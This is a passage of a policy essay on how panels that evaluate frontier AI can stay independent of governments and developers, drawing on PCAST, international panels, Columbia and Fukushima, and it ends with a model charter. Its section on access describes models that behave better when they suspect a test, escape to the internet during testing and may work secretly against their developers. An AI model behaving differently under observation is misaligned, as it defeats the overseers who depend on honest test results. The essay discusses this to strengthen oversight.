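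On 3 December the task force met companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January. At the meeting, officials repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries in cryptography pose no immediate and widespread threat.

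The areas the council is supposed to evaluate include liability, audits and cryptography. If its report arrives in January or February, the council will be judging arrangements the task force has already made, and a critical finding would embarrass the body that ordered the report. The council does not appear to have published anything on the subject by early December, and the White House has not said who is writing the report or what evidence they are using.

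### Members with a stake in the answer

The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) records that Trump named the council's first members on 25 March. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, lists 13, almost all of them current or former chief executives of technology companies. At least eight have a direct commercial interest in AI:

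- Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, which develops its own AI models.
- Sergey Brin co-founded Google, another developer, and used to be president of its parent company.
- Jensen Huang led Nvidia, and Lisa Su leads AMD. Both companies make AI chips.
- Michael Dell's company sells the servers that hold such chips.
- Larry Ellison and Safra Catz both hold senior posts at Oracle, which rents out computing power.
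- Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies.

Only one of the 13 members, the physicist John Martinis, is a university scientist. In Trump's first term, eight of the council's 15 members were university scientists and two were chief executives. Members from industry were usually heads of research or chief technology officers, who are more likely than chief executives to have read the technical evidence themselves. In *Trump Appoints Tech Moguls to PCAST* (2026), FABBS counts four members with doctorates and questions whether the group has enough experience of science or policy. FABBS may be partial because it represents behavioural scientists, who have no seat on the council, but its count is easy to check.

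The membership may have changed since March, when the White House said it would appoint more people soon. Huang resigned from Nvidia in November, but that alone would not end his membership, because the president appoints members as individuals.

These members have different interests. Fortune (2026) noted that Trump had left out Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the list includes nobody from Anthropic. A finding that the most capable models are dangerous could therefore help Meta or Google if it mainly affected their rivals. The chip companies sell to all the developers and would lose from anything that slowed the whole industry. Still, most of the eight would probably not welcome a recommendation for compulsory testing before release.

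Wealth protects these members from some kinds of pressure. Zuckerberg doesn't need an unpaid seat on an advisory council, and dismissal would hardly damage his career. But his company needs the government's goodwill, and Nvidia needs the government's permission to sell advanced chips in China. An official could use those business interests to influence such a member without threatening his place on the panel.

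The fair balance requirement applies to PCAST in principle. However, *Public advocates, private advisors*, a 2024 study of the council, concludes that the law gives the president a great deal of freedom to decide what balance means. The study draws on official archives and interviews with 19 former members.

### People on both sides of the commission

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, co-chairs PCAST, the panel that will write the report, and is an outside participant in the task force that ordered it. He may later help the task force decide what to do with the findings. Sacks was the president's AI adviser earlier in the term, and his wariness of overzealous testing is well known.

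The other co-chair, Michael Kratsios, runs the White House science office. At the task force's November meeting, he discussed pre-release model testing with the commerce secretary and the national cyber director. Published lists of the task force's members are incomplete, so it is unclear whether he is formally a member. Either way, he takes part in its discussions while leading the panel that is supposed to advise it.

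Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, provides a looser connection. He was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz before joining the government, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, so he and Andreessen are former colleagues.

This overlap has some advantages. Sacks and Kratsios can tell the council what the task force needs to know, which the scientists on SAGE often could not find out from British ministers. They can also make sure the report is read. But neither man can easily tell the task force that its approach is wrong, because the approach is partly his own. When Trump named the members, Sacks said the council would make recommendations to ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI. Garisto (2026) quotes a similar statement by Kratsios. A panel can pursue that aim and still describe the risks accurately, but members who want to emphasise danger will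 know that both chairs have other priorities.

### What the council can find out

The executive order that re-established the council, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (Federal Register, 2025), directs departments to give it scientific and technical information "when requested by the PCAST Co-Chairs". A member who suspects that a briefing left something out must therefore persuade Sacks or Kratsios to ask for it. The co-chairs also decide whether to request security clearances for members who lack them. If a department refuses a request, the council cannot go to court, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

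The Energy Department funds the council and provides its administrative and technical support. The energy secretary also carries out most of the president's duties towards the council under FACA. Chris Wright was energy secretary in 2025, when his department violated FACA by assembling the Climate Working Group without a charter.

It is unclear who would do the daily work on a report. The council's executive director, the roboticist Lynne Parker, left in August 2025, and FABBS wrote in April 2026 that nobody had announced a successor. Chief executives are unlikely to draft a long technical report themselves. The staff who do, and the agencies that supply them, will strongly influence which evidence the members see. Those agencies will probably include CAISI, which has its own informal ties to the White House.

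Members from AI companies have an advantage over most panelists because they don't depend on officials for all their information. Zuckerberg can find out what Meta's tests have shown, and Brin probably knows people who can tell him about Google's. They could use what they learn to spot gaps in an official briefing, much as Feynman used what NASA's engineers had told him. But an executive who volunteers bad results about his own product harms his company, and he may not be believed if he volunteers them about a competitor's.

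### How earlier councils handled drafts

Past practice suggests that officials will see the report before the public does. *Public advocates, private advisors* describes how Allan Bromley, who chaired the council under George H.W. Bush, sent its draft reports to cabinet members for comment before finalising them. Later members described testing recommendations on officials in advance. One who served under Obama called the council a "reflection of the executive branch".

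Most of the drafting happens in working groups whose papers are not public. Full meetings are normally open, but the science adviser can close all or part of one. George H. W. Bush's council held 11 closed meetings in three years. After publishers sued, the White House released the council's agendas and minutes, and in December 1992, a month before Bush left office, it published all seven of the council's reports at once. The councils under Clinton and George W. Bush held only one closed meeting in 16 years. Under Obama, all 46 meetings included a closed part.

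The study argues that privacy gives PCAST more autonomy because members can debate frankly. That is true of privacy from journalists and lobbyists, but a closed meeting gives members no privacy from the executive because a senior White House official chairs it. Closing meetings also makes it harder for outsiders to discover whether an official's comment changed a conclusion.

According to the study, the council has always had two roles, giving presidents substantive advice and lending its members' prestige to decisions presidents have already made. Officials' involvement is natural in the second role but makes the council's advice less credible. If the AI report mainly endorses the September accord, readers will struggle to tell which role the council was playing.

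### Five panels compared

Other governments have set up their panels differently. The table compares PCAST with four other panels on AI, based on their founding rules or, where those rules don't cover a point, their practice.

| | PCAST | International AI Safety Report | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel | California working group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | White House | Governments nominate advisers; the chair recruits writers | Experts apply | UN secretary-general, after an open call | Governor |
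| Who appoints | President | UK government chose the chair | European Commission | UN General Assembly | Governor |
| Who staffs | Energy Department and White House | Britain's AISI | Commission's AI Office | UN Secretariat | Leaders' own institutions |
| What it can demand | Agency information, through the co-chairs | Nothing | Company information, through the Commission | Nothing | Nothing |
| Who settles the text | Council, after officials comment | Chair and writers | Panel | Panel | Three leaders |
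| Who releases it | White House, in practice | UK government | Alerts go to the Commission | Panel reports to a UN meeting | Three leaders |

### The International AI Safety Report

Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report after hosting a summit on AI safety in November 2023, and chose the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. For the first full edition, in January 2025, 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of an advisory panel. These advisers commented on drafts, but Bengio and the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content. Their task was to summarise existing research without recommending policies.

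The arrangement was tested early, in 2024, when the adviser from Ireland objected to the language of the interim report. He thought it made humanity's prospects look bleak whatever governments did, and that this could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. The report was published with the language unchanged and his dissent included. That was a good response, because readers could judge the objection for themselves.

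The United States took part in the first edition but did not back the second, which came out in February 2026. If a single government had commissioned the report, such a withdrawal might have ended the project. But the report still depends heavily on Britain, which supplies the secretariat through AISI. AISI's own tests are among the evidence that the report has to weigh. A British government that disliked the report could probably do it more harm by withdrawing the staff than by lobbying the writers.

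### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act of 2024 created a panel of independent experts to help enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, selects up to 60 people from those who apply. They must not take instructions from anyone and must be independent of every AI developer, a requirement that would exclude most members of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST).

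This panel comes closest to having investigative powers. If it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a formal alert. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf.

In each case the Commission decides whether to act. A panel that alerts it to a dangerous model cannot force it to investigate, and the Act does not require anyone to publish the alert. The Commission might hesitate to act during a trade dispute with the developer's home country, for example. If it ignored the alert, the experts would know, but their duties of confidentiality could prevent them from saying so publicly.

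### The United Nations' scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the members from more than 2,600 applicants, and the Assembly voted on his list in February 2026.

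The list of panel members passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Guterres answered that the world needed an independent source of knowledge about AI that all countries could use, whatever their resources. The disagreement was more about whether the UN should have such a panel than about any particular member.

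Governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries for policymakers line by line, which lets a single determined government hold up a sentence. The AI panel's founding resolution gives them no such vote. The AI panel therefore has more freedom over wording, but governments may also find it easier to ignore a text they never approved. The panel covers only civilian uses of AI, and its task, like that of Bengio's group, is to assess existing research.

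### California's working group

The California group's findings can be compared with earlier statements by the governor who appointed it. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. He also said that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and asked experts to help design rules based on evidence.

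Newsom chose three people to lead the work: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Li had publicly opposed the bill a few weeks earlier, and Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned against it, had invested in her company. A critic could reasonably have expected the report to defend the veto.

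The final report, published in June 2025, partly supported Newsom's position by advising against relying only on the amount of computing used in training to decide which models to regulate. But it recommended that developers disclose more about safety, that outsiders assess their models, and that the law protect whistleblowers. The vetoed bill had contained versions of all three. The report added that evidence of some severe risks had grown since the veto.

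Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced SB 1047, drew on the group's work for a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. SB 53 identifies frontier models by the computing power used to train them, the kind of test Newsom had criticised a year before.

Li's earlier opposition was therefore a poor guide to the group's recommendations. This is only modest evidence of independence, because Newsom had asked for workable rules and moderate proposals suited him. The group would have faced a harder test if it had concluded that he should have signed the original bill, or that the state needed no new law. It did at least publish a draft in March 2025 and invite comments before finishing, so outsiders could see how the text developed.

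### Many governments, but only published evidence

Spreading nominations across many governments makes membership much harder to manipulate. If 30 countries each choose one adviser, a government that sends a loyal official gets one seat in 30, and the other 29 advisers have reason to notice if that official repeats his minister's views. The United States refused to support two of these panels, but this did not stop either of them.

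But the same breadth of membership makes it difficult to give a panel secret evidence. American officials are unlikely to show classified test results to a group that includes Chinese nominees, and Chinese officials would be just as cautious. Companies worry about leaks to competitors. Governments can agree more easily on a review that reveals no secrets, so the international panels review published research and run no tests of their own.

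A panel of this kind has independent members, but its findings depend on what other people decide to publish. Suppose developers and governments have run 100 safety tests, and 30 found dangerous behaviour. They publish all 70 reassuring results but only 10 of the bad ones. A review of the published tests will find dangerous behaviour in 10 out of 80, or 12.5%, when the true figure is 30%. Adding reviewers from more countries would not change that number. Experienced reviewers would suspect that results were missing but could not tell how many.

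Reviews of published work are still useful, because a minister or a journalist has no time to read thousands of papers and may not know which ones are sound. Reviews can also point out where evidence is missing. They are much less suited to judging whether a particular new model is safe, since its most important tests may be a few weeks old and confidential.

The executive has much more control over PCAST than over either international panel, but PCAST can ask any federal department for unpublished test results. It could therefore learn more about current models than either panel, if Sacks and Kratsios choose to ask.

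## Safeguards for panels that evaluate AI

A panel that evaluates AI needs safeguards against influence from both the executive and the developer, because both brief it. The developer of a frontier model holds the model, most of the records, and the results of tests that nobody else has seen. By contrast, a government that commissions an outside evaluation of a flood barrier holds most of the records itself.

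A second briefer helps only if it has its own sources. Suppose a developer and government officials both brief a panel on a model with a serious fault, and each would leave out a known fault half the time. If the officials found the fault in their own tests and decide separately what to say, the panel hears about it 75% of the time. If they know only what the developer tells them, their briefing adds nothing, and the panel hears about it 50% of the time. The American and British testing bodies run their own tests but rely on developers to hand over unreleased models, so their situation is probably between these two cases.

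### What a panel needs from the developer

A panel needs time with the model, and developers have given outside testers very little. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of dangerous biology, agreed with OpenAI to assess its Astra model in five business days. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, then got only four days. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

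Government testers have sometimes had little time with a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's collection of figures from developers' own documents, reports that AISI had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 and that its American counterpart had a week. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, declined to give any formal assessment of that model because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long. A panel ordered to reach a verdict by a fixed date might find it harder to decline.

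Models also often suspect that they are being tested, and they may behave better when they do. OpenAI lists this among the limitations of its alignment tests on Astra. Suppose a model suspects a test in 80% of tasks and misbehaves in 1% of those, but misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it takes to be real. A panel that sees only the model's actions will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2.8%. If the panel can also read the reasoning records (the text a model writes while working towards an answer), it can exclude the tasks in which the model mentioned a test and find the 10% rate.

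This method fails if the model suspects a test without writing it down. The panel also needs details of the model's training, because a lack of such comments in the records is weak evidence if the developer's training discouraged the model from mentioning tests. Test results still have some value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit, told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current models were not gaming their tasks to pursue very long-term goals.

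OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026 are an example of fuller access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names them as Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, with access to unreleased models, training data, records of flagged behaviour and OpenAI's researchers. It will examine whether training gave models a reason to work secretly against their developers, and whether anyone would notice if they did.

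*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes the conditions on Apollo's access to OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which is valuable because readers can then see that something was left out. The newsletter still describes the arrangement as falling short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

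Employees may also be afraid to talk to evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The Challenger commission learned its most important facts from engineers who bypassed the official briefing, and a panel on AI would lose this kind of source if staff expected to be dismissed for speaking.

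### Private evaluators and their standards

Private evaluators have the most experience of bargaining with developers, and a panel may have to rely on their reports. Several have adopted AEF-1, the standard with the 20-day figure, from an industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, says it asks for versions of a model without safety filters, accepts no payment that depends on results, chooses its own methods, and states in its public report when its access was inadequate. Developers may identify confidential information for removal but can't hide poor results.

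AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have access equal to that of a developer's highly privileged employees, direct contact with the company's board, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. It also says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, apparently would not meet that condition, because NPR reports that it also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses.

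AEF-1's conflict-of-interest checklist asks whether evaluators work for the developer during the evaluation, but not whether they recently left or have a job offer (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). In one METR assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was discussing a job with the company, and METR could still truthfully answer "No" to the checklist's question. AEF-1's general clause on disclosing relevant conflicts might cover such cases, but it lets the evaluator decide what is relevant. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about conflicts in the previous 48 months.

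Money can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that small evaluators may come to depend on the companies they assess. They cite Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked its fraud. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it said in one report that its need for unreleased models and free computing gave it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

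Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a body to audit the auditors. They also define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. A panel working today should therefore admit that it can't rule out deception.

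### The auditors promised in the White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 made outside auditing official policy but not compulsory. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, six companies agreed to four layers of control: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the auditor's reports. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

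The companies will hire their own auditors, who will report to the companies' boards. Reuters reports that the companies aim to have the board committees review compliance by 31 January. The auditors' reports could be useful to PCAST, but the council would have to want them and obtain them. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that David Sacks, the council's co-chair, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

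Legal duties are only beginning to appear. According to NPR, no law requires third-party evaluation, but MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes auditors' access as becoming a legal obligation and mentions that the governor of Illinois had signed a bill, SB 315.

Other proposals would change who pays. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a body to accredit and fund evaluators. The Federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) responds to the June order on advanced AI, which lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the secret standard for especially capable models and decide which models meet it. The paper proposes that government-sponsored research centres assess the models instead. These centres take no money from developers, but they still depend on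 the executive for their contracts.

### The Columbia board

Safeguards against influence by the executive are older than safeguards against influence by AI developers. NASA set up an investigation board as soon as the space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. The agency wrote the board's charter and chose its chairman, the retired admiral Harold Gehman, even though NASA's own conduct was in question.

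Members of Congress objected at once, and NASA revised the charter within a week. SpaceNews (2003) reproduces a letter of 7 February in which Representative Gordon called the changes "a step in the right direction" but not enough. *NASA adjusts independent panel after Congressional criticism* (2003) reports that a few days later NASA removed every reference to its own oversight of the board, dropped the deadline and provided for public release. A further revision on 18 February gave the board final authority over the NASA staff who helped it and let it use outsiders, according to Fox News' *Rules Governing Columbia Investigative Board Changed to Reflect Independence From NASA*. In March NASA's administrator, O'Keefe (2003), told Gehman that officials who had no part in the flight would lead the agency's support teams.

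NASA managers had publicly doubted that a piece of insulating foam could have destroyed the shuttle. The board used its freedom to test this by having a block of foam fired at a section of wing, where it tore a large hole. In its report that August, the board blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam.

No second board worked under the original charter, so nobody can say how much the revisions mattered or whether Gehman would have been just as critical without them. The case does show that a government can give a panel more independence within weeks, while the work is under way, and still get a report in under seven months, though NASA acted only because Congress was pressing it.

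### The two Fukushima inquiries

Japan came closer to a comparison after the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011. Prime Minister Naoto Kan appointed one inquiry. Opposition parties doubted that it would be independent, and parliament passed a law to create another. *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013) compares the reports of both inquiries, a private think tank and TEPCO, which ran the plant.

| | Cabinet inquiry | Diet inquiry |
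|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members | Prime minister | 30 members of the Diet |
| Power to compel evidence | None | Could call on the Diet's investigative powers |
| Hearings | Closed | Mostly open |
| Scale | Almost 800 interviews | Almost 1,200 people |
| Start | June 2011 | December 2011 |
| Why the plant was unprepared | Clear blame for TEPCO, vaguer criticism of regulators | Collusion between government, regulators and TEPCO |
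| Cause of the damage | Most likely the tsunami | Earthquake damage to one reactor also possible |
| Kan's intervention | Inappropriate, but little effect on site | Helped to make the accident worse |

The Diet inquiry was much blunter about the government than the cabinet inquiry, which noted that officials had believed in a "myth of safety" but did not explain where the myth came from. This difference is consistent with inquiries going easier on whoever appoints them.

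But several other differences could explain the gap. The Diet inquiry started six months later and could read the cabinet inquiry's interim report. It had different members as well as different powers. Some of the parties behind it opposed Kan, which might explain its harsher verdict on him, and Kan had left office before either inquiry reported. The opposition had also feared that the cabinet inquiry would blame earlier governments, but it did not.

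The think tank's report makes the role of legal powers harder to judge. Its panel had no such powers, and TEPCO's top executives refused to be interviewed or to release documents. The report still called the disaster "man-made", and explained the safety myth, five months before the Diet inquiry reported. But it had to rely heavily on the cabinet inquiry's interim report for the technical course of the accident. This suggests that a panel needs both independence to criticise officials and access to find out what happened.

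Independence did not guarantee accuracy either. Only the Diet inquiry suspected serious earthquake damage, and the other three thought it unlikely or ruled it out.

TEPCO's inquiry into the Fukushima disaster is a warning about the auditors that AI companies are hiring. The company asked seven outside experts to verify its own staff's findings. Their chairman later admitted that they "had no authority", that he had attended none of the hearings, and that he had come to trust TEPCO's people after talking to them. TEPCO said in its report that nobody could have anticipated the tsunami. After a public outcry, the company abandoned many of its claims about who was responsible.

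### Safeguards before the work starts

A panel that can amend its terms of reference is harder to steer away from the likely problem. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method for judging whether attackers could retrain an open-weight model to be dangerous in biology or hacking, but not whether OpenAI should release the model. That was a legitimate task, but a panel with the same terms could not tell a minister whether release was safe. The LSE survey found its strongest link with favourable reports at the question-setting stage, which supports letting panels amend their terms but does not prove that this works. Panels may stray from their original task, so amendments need an early deadline.

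When outside bodies such as academies and legislatures nominate a panel's members, officials cannot fill it with people whose views they already know. This takes longer, and the outside bodies have leanings of their own. The Diet inquiry is modest evidence for outside nomination.

Disclosing interests reveals ties but does not remove the bias they create. Banning experts with ties would remove more bias, but it would also exclude many qualified people because the field is small. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety consultant, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. Bak-Coleman describes a compromise that two American heart associations use for their medical guidelines. Experts with a relevant tie, including one to a competitor, may join the discussion but not vote.

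Fixed terms protect members from dismissal over an unwelcome finding. The removal of all 17 vaccine advisers in 2025 shows that the danger is real, but no study seems to have compared panels with and without fixed terms. Fixed terms also make it hard for a government to replace a member who turns out to be lazy or incompetent.

### Safeguards during the work

A panel with its own staff and budget does not have to let the department's officials choose its reading and write its first draft. Hiring takes months and costs money, so there is good reason to keep a small permanent staff instead of hiring again for each model. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gained the right to outside staff in its third week, and a panel could likewise borrow experts while it hires its own.

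The power to demand documents should include a complete list of the tests that the developer and the government have run. A bad result is easiest to hide when the panel doesn't know it exists, and a list would tell the panel which tests were run even if some entries stay confidential. The Fukushima think tank's trouble with TEPCO is good evidence that a panel without such powers will miss technical facts.

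The panel also needs to run its own tests, because whoever designs a test can influence even a careful panel. The Columbia foam test is the best illustration. Testing AI carries risks, though, and AISI's incident was not the only one. OpenAI has disclosed that its models also reached the public internet during tests by the company Irregular, which had meant to keep them isolated.

A published log of briefings would record who briefed the panel, when they did so, which documents they used and which requests they refused. It would cost almost nothing and would let outsiders notice one-sided briefing in time to correct it. Some people may speak less freely if their names will appear, and officials may try to persuade the panel in private instead. No one appears to have tested such logs. The best argument for them is that readers learned how officials had guided the Climate Working Group only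 from emails released after a lawsuit.

Hearing informed critics has the best experimental support of these measures. In experiments by Brenner and colleagues, just thinking about the side they had not heard made people less biased. Critics should speak in the first week, before members settle on a view. Hearing them takes time and risks giving a weak objection the same standing as a strong one. Critics of a secret model also need some access to it so that they don't have to guess.

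### Safeguards for the report

Minority reports keep a majority, or a chair close to the executive, from hiding disagreement behind vague wording, but they can also blur the panel's message and reward members who like attention. The evidence on minority reports is indirect. *Lessons From Fukushima* found that the four Fukushima reports together gave a fuller picture than any one of them, partly because their disagreements exposed open questions. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum similarly asks companies to let evaluators explain how their conclusions differ.

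Publication by default prevents officials from withholding a report or delaying its release until after the decision. The report should also state what the panel did not examine and what was withheld. After the Skipjack review, NIST used a finding about a cipher to reassure people about key storage, which the panel had not covered. A prominent list of omissions would have made the mistake easier to spot, though it would not have stopped NIST. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets a sensible minimum for what to disclose about each evaluation: its purpose, its method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results, and any conflicts of interest.

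### Objections

The most serious objection is that secrets may leak. A stolen model can't be recalled, and a detailed account of how it breaks into computers could help criminals. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors see the most sensitive material at the developer's premises under strict confidentiality. The evaluator also has secrets to protect, because a developer that sees the test questions can train a model to pass them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues for protecting both sides. MINT Research cites three Google DeepMind researchers who wrote that Google can't see the evaluator's prompts in one such arrangement, so such protection is already possible for some tests. These measures reduce the risk of leaks but require the public to take more on trust.

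Delay is harder to address. NASA grounded the shuttle fleet during the Columbia board's seven-month investigation, but no AI developer is likely to pause for that long. Brundage and colleagues point out that changes to a system can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. A panel can save time by having staff and contracts ready before the model is finished, and by starting its tests on earlier versions. It should also be free to report that the evidence is insufficient, as Apollo in effect did. Some delay will remain, and whether it is worth accepting depends on how much harm the model could do.

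Finally, a panel that keeps its distance may lose access and influence. This is plainly a risk where access is voluntary. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that AI companies often deny full access to evaluators who have no relationship with them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this. Until one exists, Apollo's arrangement is probably the best available model. Its staff work closely with OpenAI's, but the two organizations agreed in advance on what Apollo could publish. Close contact does less damage to an evaluator's independence when the company can't withdraw the right to publish after seeing the findings.

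### A model charter

Suppose a developer plans to release a frontier model in two months, and a department asks seven outsiders whether the release would be safe. The charter below allows 40 business days: five to settle the question and hear critics, 20 for testing, ten for drafting and corrections, and five for disputes over secrecy. The 30 days of access in the June order are only about 21 business days, which is enough time for the tests but little else. Clauses 6 and 7 would bind the developer only if a law or a signed contract backed them.

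1. *Question.* The department publishes the level of risk it will accept. The panel judges whether the evidence shows that the model, with its planned safeguards, stays below that level. It may answer yes, no, or that the evidence is insufficient. (How much risk to accept is a political decision, so the department has to make it openly.)
2. *Amendments.* The panel may widen the question or extend the deadline during the first five days. If the department objects, the panel publishes the objection.
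3. *Members.* A national academy nominates five members and the legislature two, one from each main party. The department may reject one nominee, with published reasons. The members elect their own chair and serve until the report is out. Only the body that nominated a member may remove that member, and only for misconduct or incapacity.
4. *Interests.* Members and staff disclose every job, contract, shareholding, grant, job discussion and close family tie involving an AI developer in the past four years. Anyone with a current financial interest in this developer or a competitor may advise but not vote.
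5. *Staff and money.* The panel hires its own secretariat from a budget fixed at the start. Officials on loan may explain facts but may not draft conclusions.
6. *Access.* Before testing starts, the developer supplies the model with and without its safeguards, the reasoning records, relevant training details, and a list of every safety test it has run, including unfinished ones. The department supplies the same list for government tests. The panel chooses its own tests and has the model for at least 20 business days. If the developer changes the model substantially, the period starts again.
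7. *Interviews.* The panel may speak privately to any official or any employee of the developer. Neither employer may punish anyone for answering.
8. *Briefing log.* Each week the panel publishes who briefed it, on what subject, and which requests they refused. It may withhold the name of an employee who fears reprisals.
9. *Critics.* In the first week, before the developer presents its case, the panel hears at least two informed critics and gives them enough access to make their objections specific.
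10. *Corrections.* The developer and the department have five days to point out errors in the draft. The panel decides what to change, and publishes their comments with its replies.
11. *Dissent.* Any member may add a separate opinion, which appears in the same document as the main report.
12. *Publication.* The panel publishes its report on day 40. It removes details only to protect security, trade secrets or personal privacy, and a reviewer whom the academy appoints settles disputes within the last five days. Nobody may remove a result because it is unfavourable.
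13. *Limits.* The first page names the version tested and lists what the panel did not examine, what anyone withheld, and how far it relied on the developer's word. The finding lapses if the developer substantially changes the model or its safeguards.
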